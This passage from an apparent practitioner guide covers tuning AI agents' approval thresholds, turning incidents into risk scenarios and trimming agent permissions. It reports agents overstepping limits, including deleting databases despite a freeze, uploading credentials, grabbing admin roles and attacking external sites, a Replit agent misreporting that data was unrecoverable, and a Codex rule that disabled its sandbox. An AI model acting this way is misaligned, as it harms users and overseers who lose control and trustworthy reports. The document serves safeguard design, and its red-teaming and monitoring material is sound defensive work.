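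Two more features of Utah's approach are worth copying. First, companies advance only when the evidence shows they have met the benchmarks, however much time has passed. Second, the permission expires. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's pilot ends after twelve months unless there is a decision to continue it. A company could likewise give each higher refund limit an expiry date.

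For refunds, the company could follow Nolla's stages almost exactly. It can't safely start reviewing payout changes after they are made unless it also delays the first payment to a new account. If it reviews changes every Thursday and pays customers on Fridays, the review still happens before the money leaves.

### Tuning with friction data

Many companies first notice a badly set threshold because employees complain about it. Trębacz and colleagues list the measures of friction that OpenAI watches in Auto-review:

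- how often actions go to review
- how often the reviewing model approves and rejects them
- how much delay it adds
- how often users override it
- which commands it flags most often.

A command that goes to review hundreds of times a week and always passes may warrant a narrow rule that lets it run without review. If users often override one kind of rejection, the reviewing model may be misclassifying ordinary work. A sudden increase in delay may mean the model is handling a new type of request poorly.

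However, all of them measure the burden of asking for approval, and none measures harm that nobody noticed. A company that tuned its policy only to reduce this burden would loosen it every time. OpenAI also has people and AI models search for dangerous actions that Auto-review approves. The customer-service company could require an audit of the affected refunds before accepting any change justified only by fewer approval requests.

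Utah's regulator addresses a related problem in its agreements, which require companies to treat referring a case to a physician as the system working correctly and ensure that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. A customer-service manager whose bonus depends on fewer escalations would have a reason to raise the refund limit regardless of the audit results.

Sometimes the company can ask people for fewer approvals without loosening the threshold. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computations on shared computers. It has approval controls for actions that change something. The agents can read structured records of which jobs failed and why, so they don't have to work out the cause from terminal output. In one case, a black-hole image reconstruction failed twice and then ran without failures.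 Thareja and colleagues haven't measured how much effort this saves, but an agent that can see why a job failed should propose fewer pointless retries for people to approve.

Their project also keeps the configuration of its public service in a version-controlled repository. An administrator can see each change and restore an earlier version, which makes a trial much easier to reverse.

### Loosening without a decision

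Thresholds also loosen without anyone deciding to change them. Each time a user clicks "don't ask again", a class of actions stops going to review, even though nobody has estimated its harm rate, run a trial or planned how to reverse the change.

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that starts with "python". If these are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had a very broad rule.

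62% of users had either turned off permission checks or created a standing rule by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. An administrator who read only the official policy would have had a poor idea of which commands needed approval.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set a permanent rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox turned off, so nothing the second copy did needed approval.

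Trębacz and colleagues argue that people write broad rules because constant requests to approve mundane actions frustrate them, so these users weren't necessarily careless. Besides being a security problem, a large number of broad rules is therefore evidence that the official threshold is too strict for ordinary work.

The company should count the actions that run under personal rules and include them in its random audits. If the actions turn out to be safe, it can replace the personal rules with a narrower rule for everybody. If not, it can remove the personal rules. Personal rules should also expire, say after 30 days, so that an exception made for one afternoon's work doesn't last for years.

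Auto mode suspends overly broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An administrator who wants to disable them permanently has to remove them or restrict which modes employees can use.

### Tightening at once and loosening slowly

Many safety procedures restrict an agent's autonomy faster than they expand it. One incident in 60 days is enough to stop a Meta runbook from landing changes automatically, while a clean record takes weeks to build. Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list while the company was still collecting the cases it needed to advance.

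The costs justify some of this, because one fraudulent payout change costs the company as much as 5,000 reviews. Evidence of harm also arrives late. By the time a customer complains, the same impostor may have submitted ten more requests.

A rule that tightens review after any harm will often do so by mistake. Suppose 0.01% of payout changes are fraudulent, less than half the rate at which review becomes worthwhile. The chance of at least one fraud in 13,500 changes is 1 − e^(−1.35), or about 74%. A company that restored full review after every fraud would usually do so before it had enough evidence to justify anything else, even though letting the changes run without review would cost less.

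Tightening thresholds can also make people less safe if it adds approval requests. Reviewers tire, and users who find the requests unbearable turn them off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If a company adds an approval step after every incident and never removes one, fatigue will eventually push its staff towards doing the same.

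A temporary restriction avoids much of this. When the company discovers a fraud, it can immediately hold all similar actions for, say, two weeks while someone investigates. If the cause was a trick that others can repeat, such as a forged bank letter that the system accepts, the restriction should stay until the company fixes the weakness. If an employee mistyped an order number, the company can add the case to its harm estimate and let the restriction lapse.

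The company can also tighten controls without asking people for more approvals. It could delay the first payment to a new account or lower the daily limit on refunds. Both limit the damage without relying on a tired reviewer.

Loosening a rule should take longer than tightening it, but it should still happen. Once the upper bound for a class of actions falls below the threshold, the harm that another month of review is likely to prevent no longer justifies the effort. Reconsidering each rule on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, would keep old restrictions from staying in place only because nobody had looked at them.

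### When the model changes

All of this evidence describes a particular model with particular instructions and tools. If the supplier replaces the model, the 13,500 clean actions will have come from a system the company no longer uses.

The difference between models can be very large. In tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026, prompt injections succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access as against the latest Claude models with permission checks off. These models come from different companies and ran in different software, and successive versions of one model may be much closer. But a company can't assume they will be close for its own actions until it has tested them.

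New versions often improve. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. But a version that is better overall can still make new mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more information about its environment, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

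Old tests can also make a new model look safer than it is. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that wasn't among those tested. The newer models resisted them, which is encouraging, but an attacker would adjust the attacks to whichever model the company now uses.

To avoid starting again from nothing, the company can replay several thousand recorded customer messages through the new model with the tools disconnected, and compare the tool calls it proposes with the old model's. Auditors then need to examine only the differences. The method works best for the first few calls in each case. Once the new model proposes a different lookup, the recorded results no longer match it, and the rest of the case needs a simulated system.

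The company could then give the old evidence partial credit. If *w* is the weight of an old action compared with a new one, the effective number of clean actions is

*n* = *w*·*n*(old) + *n*(new).

With *w* at 0.2, the 13,500 old payout changes count as 2,700, and the company needs another 10,800. The data don't determine *w*, so somebody has to choose a value and explain why. A value of 0.8 might be reasonable for a minor update that proposed identical calls in nearly every replayed case, and zero for a model from a different supplier.

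While it gathers new evidence, the company should return to an earlier stage of review for any action it can't easily reverse. For a month, it might again audit every refund of €50 to €80 after the refund is issued. Payout changes never left human review, so the payments team only needs to know that the model has changed and that the agent may now make different mistakes from the ones they are used to.

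Every record should include the model's version. If the model behind a runbook changed on day 30, Meta's 60-day rule would combine data from two different systems. Adams and colleagues list changes in model behaviour among the reasons for caution about their results. The problem is greater where users can choose their own agent. Pegasus AI Studio offers five, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a clean track record with one is weak evidence about another.

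Some suppliers update a model without changing its name. If the company can't lock the version it uses, it can run the same few hundred planted cases every night. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to suspend the looser limits until someone finds out what changed.

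## Turning incidents into new risk scenarios

If wrong refunds become more common, the company can lower a limit. But when an incident involves a kind of harm that the policy doesn't cover, or covers in writing but not in practice, the company has to write a new risk scenario or correct an old one. Near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody loses anything, are as useful for this as real losses.

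### A payout change the customer never requested

The company already has a scenario in which a stranger asks for a new payout account, and the safeguard is a confirmation sent to the contact details on file. Yet the impostor's Monday request for customer 30418 went through, and only the customer's complaint on Wednesday prevented a loss.

An investigator first reconstructs the case from the trace. The reviewing model allowed the change, and a payments employee approved it twelve seconds after opening the request. The trace contains no confirmation message, because the company had written that safeguard into the scenario but never built it into the gateway.

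Telling staff to read more carefully would achieve little, so the investigator should check what the approval request displayed rather than blame the employee for those twelve seconds. If it didn't show that the email came from an address first seen the day before, even a careful reader had little chance of spotting the fraud.

Next, the investigator generalises the case by deciding which details mattered. A rule against the impostor's email address would stop only this impostor, while a rule that held every message from a new address would delay thousands of honest customers. What mattered was that someone the company hadn't verified could redirect a customer's money. A thief could do similar damage by changing the customer's email address, as in the Instagram thefts, so the revised scenario covers contact details too. It also has a test and an owner:

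| Part | Old scenario | Revised scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stranger posing as the customer asks for a new payout account | Someone the company hasn't verified asks to change a payout account, email address or phone number |
| Path | The agent makes the change | The agent proposes the change, and the reviewers approve it without proof of identity |
| Consequence | Later payments go to the stranger | The same, or the stranger receives the customer's security codes |
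| Safeguard | A confirmation to the details on file | The gateway refuses the change until the customer confirms it through contact details at least 14 days old |
| Test | None | A replay of Monday's case, with variations |
| Owner | None | The head of payments, who reviews the scenario every quarter |

The new safeguard is probably worth its cost. If one change in 1,000 is fraudulent, the frauds that the payments team misses cost an average of $1 per change. A confirmation that stops 95% of them saves 95 cents per change, and an automatic message costs much less than that. However, some genuine customers will have lost access to their old email and phone and will need another way to prove their identity. Impostors will claim to need it too, so that route requires its own scenario.

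To test the revision, the company replays Monday's email with the real payment service disconnected and checks that the gateway refuses the change. It then tries the same request through chat, through a second agent, and after a change of email address. Some tests should use genuine requests, which the gateway must allow once the customer confirms. A colleague who didn't write the rule should prepare a few more cases and keep them secret until the rule is finished.

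The scenario's owner should be a named person with the authority to get the gateway fixed when a test fails. If the owner is "security" in general, a failed test may end up in a report that nobody acts on.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared code server). Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

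Claude Code's auto mode has more than twenty default block rules in four groups. The logged events, and three further examples that Anthropic adapted from the log, correspond to these groups:

| What the agent did or tried to do | Corresponding group of block rules |
|---|---|
| Deleted remote branches | Destroying data or sending it outside |
| Uploaded a credential to an internal cluster | Crossing trust boundaries, which includes sending data to a service the user never specified |
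| Attempted migrations on a production database | Bypassing review or affecting others, which includes changing shared resources |
| Searched for other credentials after a login error | Crossing trust boundaries |
| Tried to share a script through a public code-sharing service | Destroying data or sending it outside |
| Retried a failed release with its safety check turned off | Bypassing review or affecting others |

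Anthropic doesn't state which event prompted which rule, and it may have written some rules before any incident. The fourth group covers actions that weaken security, such as turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions. None of the examples Anthropic published from the log falls in this group, so a company that wrote rules only for harm it had already seen might have left it out.

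Auto mode's rules are much broader than the incidents. The reviewing model must judge what a command would do in practice, and treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user permits it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Exceptions keep the rules from blocking ordinary work, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

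The 52 test cases of overreaching agents also came from real incidents, and auto mode missed 17% of them. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. If the 52 cases were spread evenly over twenty rules, each rule would have fewer than three.

Anthropic measured the miss rate on the same cases it had used to tune the fast filter and compare designs for the reviewing model, so the reported rate may be somewhat too low. For the same reason, the company's colleague should keep some payout tests secret.

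In August 2026, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a server cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
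- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

Afterwards, Claude either found a safer method or asked the user. The case of the nearly published report closely resembles the earlier case of the script, so a rule about a kind of action can catch new examples of it. But Anthropic selected these cases, and they don't show how often auto mode misses similar actions.

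### Apollo's retest on unseen cases

Outside testers can supply cases that the developers haven't tuned against. As part of a two-week pilot, Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and kept a separate set to itself.

After Anthropic's changes, the reviewing model can check whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination, and it has explicit rules on where secrets and confidential data may go. When Apollo retested, the combined miss rate on the shared and secret sets had fallen from 12% to 7%.

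If the earlier version also missed 12% of the secret set, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000 attacks. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. It would therefore miss about 60 of the 120 and 18 of the other 880, or about 78 in all, which is clearly better overall. But if the same two rates applied to a kind of attack that the earlier version missed less than about 4% of the time, the new version would miss more attacks of that kind.

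The company should therefore rerun every old test after changing a rule, and weigh the new misses by how much damage each could do. It should also rerun the harmless cases. Anthropic doesn't report whether the strengthened version blocks more legitimate actions. It warns that the attacks were deliberately malicious, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but describes choices that any designer of such a system has to make. One is whether to block a risky change when the agent introduces it or when it takes effect. Blocking early can stop work that would have been harmless, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. For payout changes, the company can do both by requiring confirmation of the new account and delaying the first payment to it. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when developers release new versions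 of their monitors or when models become riskier.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model once published its results on a public GitHub page, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused internal access, built tests from the failures it had observed, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards on.

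The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low-severity. One of those misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill in its pod if it hadn't timed out. The low-severity rating may be fair if nothing important was running there. But a company shouldn't lower a rating because a command happened to time out, since a risk scenario is supposed to describe what could happen next time.

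OpenAI also notes that a model won't necessarily repeat its mistake in a replay. If an agent repeats a mistake in 30% of replays, a single clean replay is weak evidence that a fix worked. Ten clean replays are much stronger evidence, because an unfixed agent would produce them only about 3% of the time.

### Public incidents that changed the rules

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent wrote that it had panicked. It also wrote, incorrectly, that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, so its explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

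The database setup also helps explain the incident. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production. Lemkin's project was a demo app, but he estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work. In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its recovery system, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit was right to change what the agent could reach, because the agent had already ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

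An interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 is harder to interpret because Amazon disputes the published account. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four unnamed people. In that account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent deleted and recreated the environment, interrupting a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

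Amazon blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role caused the problem and could have done so with any tool or by hand. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that this affected AWS "entirely false".

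According to both accounts, the engineer's access was too broad, and Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. That is enough to write a risk scenario in which an agent inherits an engineer's broad role and deletes a live system. The dispute matters more for estimating how often this will happen. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than people do, they need stricter thresholds. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that doesn't show that the rates are equal.

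Amazon also reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers. The customer-service company should do the same, since its payout case exposed a missing safeguard even though it cost nothing.

OpenAI has had to revise its rules more than once. In July 2026, its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then reduced standing privileges, tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring. Fortune (2026) describes another new rule, which required staff to pause a training run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

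On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during an exercise meant to be offline. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case, a written argument that the system was safe enough, had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The automatic stop didn't trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If August's 30-minute rule covered this run, they were about two hours late.

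OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tested the new defences and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under the stricter rules set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or release.

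In November OpenAI also announced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case, and that a job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room fails, jobs can't get output from a model. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order, so a slow decision still delays the stop.

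A risk scenario should also list the assumptions behind its safeguard so somebody can test them. The payout confirmation works only if the impostor can't read the customer's old mailbox. If the impostor has already broken into that mailbox, they will receive the confirmation, and a phone call would be safer.

It also helps to have someone outside the team check the fix. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches. Apollo's retest of auto mode is stronger evidence because Apollo measured the result itself.

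### Rare harms, narrow rules and unreported near misses

A short incident log is a poor guide to what will go wrong next. Suppose a company has recorded 20 incidents, and 8 of them are the only ones of their kind. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of one-off cases, here 8/20, to estimate a 40% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so a new model or tool could make new kinds of incident more likely. The company can borrow scenarios from other organisations' incidents, but it will still need limits on total losses for unforeseen cases.

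A new rule can also fit the last incident too closely. After the Replit deletion, a company might decide to keep testing and production in separate databases. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment in April 2026, but its agent still deleted the production database, using an access token that worked in both environments. The scenario "the agent uses the wrong database" is therefore too narrow. "An agent doing test work can change production by any route" covers both incidents and would lead the company to check credentials as well as databases.

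When a company doesn't disclose a near miss, it can still learn from the case internally, but other organisations that run agents can't. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. Nolan (2026) describes the events as a close parallel to the later attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff knew about the wiki, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing it earlier were that the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

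On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking and disclosing such cases, along with six reports. OpenAI researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI intends to publish reports even before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. That should help others write risk scenarios sooner, though OpenAI cautions that the reports don't show how common such behaviour is.

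The customer-service company is most likely to overlook near misses in its own payments team. When an employee takes ten seconds to refuse a suspicious payout change, the log records the rejection but not the reason. A "suspected fraud" button would add one second and let someone investigate each flagged case. If the team stops nine frauds in ten, investigating only the losses leaves out 90% of the examples.

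## Adjusting an agent's identity and access from its record of use

The traces that reveal near misses also record every permission the agent has used. A company can compare these with the permissions the agent holds to find and remove access it doesn't need. This prevents the agent from misusing that access even when reviewers are too tired to catch the misuse. But the comparison works only if the company knows whose permissions the agent was using.

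### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of a user. When it acts for a user, it may take only the actions that both it and the user are permitted to take. Suppose an employee, Ana, may refund up to €200, and the customer-service agent's own account may refund up to €500. If the agent acts for Ana, the payment service should apply both limits, so the agent can refund only €200.

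Without this rule, Ana could use the agent to issue refunds she isn't allowed to issue herself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *confused deputy* problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The Instagram thefts fit that description because Meta's assistant could change the accounts' email addresses and the attackers had no right to.

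The user's rights are only an upper limit on the agent's access. An agent that looks up a delivery date for Ana doesn't need her right to issue refunds.

Customers have no account in the payment service, so when the agent answers them it acts under its own identity, which can reach every customer's records. The company can limit this access by giving the agent a credential for each case that works only for that customer. Once the case is linked to the right customer, the agent can't refund another customer with the same name. The credential doesn't prove who wrote the email, so the company still needs other checks to stop impostors.

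Microsoft (2026) warns in its July guidance on least privilege for agents that teams often fail to decide whether an agent acts as itself, for a user or as a mixture of the two. After an incident, the log may then show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

Shared accounts make it harder to tell which permissions each agent needs. Suppose the customer-service agent and an invoicing agent both sign in as "payments-bot", and the log shows that payments-bot created 40 new payees last month. Nobody can tell whether the customer-service agent needs that permission, so nobody dares to remove it. If someone steals the password, changing it stops both agents. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose.

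### When one agent hands work to another

The same rule applies when an agent delegates part of a task. Surapani and colleagues describe well-designed delegation as a chain in which authority can only shrink. If Ana's agent passes a refund to a second agent, the second agent should get permission for that refund, not for everything Ana or the first agent can do.

An agent can pass on only the rights it holds, so the agent at the top of a delegation chain needs every right the agents below it will use. In customer service, the agent that reads strangers' emails is the most exposed to manipulation, so it shouldn't be at the top. It could fill in a form with the order number and the type of request. The gateway would check the form against the company's records and give the payments agent permission to issue one refund on that order.

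Delegation also shouldn't multiply any limits, so an agent and its helpers should draw on the same daily refund total.

### Fewer permissions mean fewer requests

Scope and approval thresholds affect each other. Suppose the agent can change customers' phone numbers, and the company reviews 150 such changes a month at $2 each. Removing the permission would save $300 a month and close one route to account takeover, but customers would have to log in to the website to change their number.

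That inconvenience can outweigh the benefit. In the payout example, refusing every change was better only when the reviewer was weak. Removing a permission that nobody needs involves no such trade-off.

A temporary grant can replace many separate requests. Suppose 60 customers receive broken lamps from a faulty batch, and each lamp costs €70, above the agent's €50 refund limit. A supervisor could let the agent refund that lamp for one day, up to 60 refunds and €4,200 in total. The supervisor would then give one approval instead of 60, but without seeing any of the individual refunds. The company should therefore judge the grant by the total of €4,200 the agent could pay out, and require each order to come from the faulty batch.

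Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and making only the extra permissions temporary. These permissions should expire automatically, because temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

### Revising the agent's permissions

Excess access is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. To find the excess, the company running the agent first lists what the agent's credentials permit. It cannot rely on the agent's instructions for this list, because a credential may permit far more than its purpose requires, as happened at PocketOS.

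Next, the company compares the list with the traces. With invented figures for one quarter and about 24,000 cases, the result might be:

| Permission | Times used | What the company finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order in the case | 23,600 | Needed | Keep |
| Refund the original card | 21,600 | Needed | Keep, with the existing limits |
| Search all customer records | 7,400 | The order lookup gives the same answer | Remove |
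| Change a payout account | 1,500 | Needed | Keep, with confirmation and approval |
| Refund a different card | 35 | Needed when a card has expired | Grant for one case at a time |
| Freeze payouts to an account | 0 | Needed during an account takeover | Keep |
| Create a new payee | 0 | Left over from a trial | Remove |

Relying on usage counts alone would have led to two mistakes. The agent searched all customer records in almost a third of cases, but only to find order numbers that it could have looked up with the customer's email address. The search also exposed thousands of other customers' details to an agent that reads strangers' messages.

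The opposite mistake would be to remove the permission to freeze payouts. If the company needs it twice a year on average, and the cases are independent, the chance of no use in 90 days is e^(−0.49), or about 61%. The company would have to monitor use for 18 months to have a 95% chance of seeing the permission used. It should check its risk scenarios and ask the payments team before removing any permission that looks unused. Wrongly removing this one could be expensive because a freeze limits harm.

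Before removing the customer search, the company can replay a few hundred old cases in a test system without it. If the agent resolves about as many as before, the company turns the permission off for real customers. It should then compare completed cases, handling times and escalations with those from before the change. A blocked attempt to use the search doesn't show that the agent needs it, because the agent may finish the case another way.

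If cases start failing, the owner can approve a narrower replacement, such as a search limited to the customer's own household, with an expiry date. The company should also repeat the comparison whenever the agent's job changes. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent read access, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants far more access than the repairs require.

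### Fitting access to each task

A quarterly revision still gives the agent the same permissions in every case. For ordinary software, developers can often work out the necessary permissions from the code. S&P Global (2026) describes AWS Policy Autopilot, which drafts an initial policy from the AWS calls it finds in an application.

An agent has no fixed program to analyse in this way. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. But by then it has read text from other people, which could influence any model that writes the new policy.

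Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address this by separating reductions in access from expansions. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
2. Software blocks every call that the rules don't allow.
3. After a tool returns its result, the model can propose new rules.
4. A *solver*, a program that checks logical conditions, compares the new rules with the old ones. If they permit nothing new, they take effect automatically. If they permit anything new, they need approval.

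In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the agent needs more tools, and this expansion requires approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the system automatically restricts messages to that person. A later email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes adding permission to send email, the solver classifies that as an expansion, which requires approval.

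Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work with hidden attacks. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In both tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the rules the model wrote, not from the approvals. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

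Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would see few of them. But the guarantee depends on how sound the first policy and the approvals are. In customer service, the model would derive the first policy from the customer's request, which an impostor may have written. If the impostor asks for a new payout account, a policy that permits the change is not an expansion that a reviewer would be asked to approve. Progent also supports fixed rules that policies for individual tasks can't override, and the company would need one that forbids payout changes without confirmation.

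### Lending access for a limited time

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions and borrows others when it needs them. The owner sets the most it can borrow. Each loan expires, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

*s* × the sum of *h·w* over all borrowed permissions.

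Here *w* measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of access rights.

In their example, a coding agent fixing a failing build borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes to repair it. The total cost is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both for 20 minutes from the start. These numbers come from a simulation with chosen settings, and nobody has yet tested the full system.

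The forbidden combination in the example is contact with untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send or change something outside. Forbidding it would rule out the current customer-service agent, which reads strangers' emails, sees bank details and sends replies. The company could split the work, with one session turning the email into a form and another acting on the form. That would remove hidden instructions, but an impostor's request for a new payout account would still produce a valid form.

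A budget also limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but it doesn't limit how much damage the agent does with that access. An agent can copy a customer's bank details in seconds, for example. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

Their proposal includes a slower revision much like the quarterly one. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, its owner considers adding it to the baseline. If the agent doesn't use a baseline permission for some time, the owner considers removing it. The owner has to decide because frequent use shows that a permission is useful but doesn't show that it is safe to hold permanently.

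### Roles for an agent with no history

A new agent has no record of use. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, create one by running the agent repeatedly in a test environment and removing tools to see what happens. They define the necessity of a tool for a task as

P(success with the tool) − P(success without it),

with the other available tools held constant. Testing every combination would take too long, so a model learns from a limited number of trials and predicts the rest. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and searches for a small set of tools for each role, preferring sets in which a compromised tool leads to few dangerous ones.

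One test agent had 47 tools and often had to find out why a software release had failed and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut its success rate on this job from 93% to 5%, so that tool's necessity was 0.88. The agent also used a command line in 31% of runs, but removing it made no measurable difference because the agent read copies of the same logs in cloud storage. The customer search showed the same pattern.

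Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks. The last column shows the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point:

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | High-risk tools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Roles from past use (RoleMiner) | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
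| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

RoleMiner dropped tools that the agent rarely used but needed, and kept dangerous tools that the agent used often. In a separate test of single tools and pairs of tools, frequency of use correctly predicted whether they were needed 66.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for PRISM. A company that relies only on usage counts is likely to make many mistakes about which tools an agent needs.

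The comparison with Progent is less convincing. PRISM is designed to minimise the quantity in the last column, so it should do well there. Luo and colleagues also ran 486 AgentDojo attacks, and a high-risk action ran in 6.1% of cases with PRISM and 20.5% with Progent. But they wrote Progent's policies themselves for each type of task, whereas Shi and colleagues had a model write and update them for each task.

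The results of PRISM's trials also depend on how success is defined. If the test counts a change to a payout account as a success even when the agent sends the customer no confirmation, the confirmation tool will appear unnecessary. Before using this method, the company would have to make the test require the confirmation and add an account takeover in which the agent needs to freeze payouts.

### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

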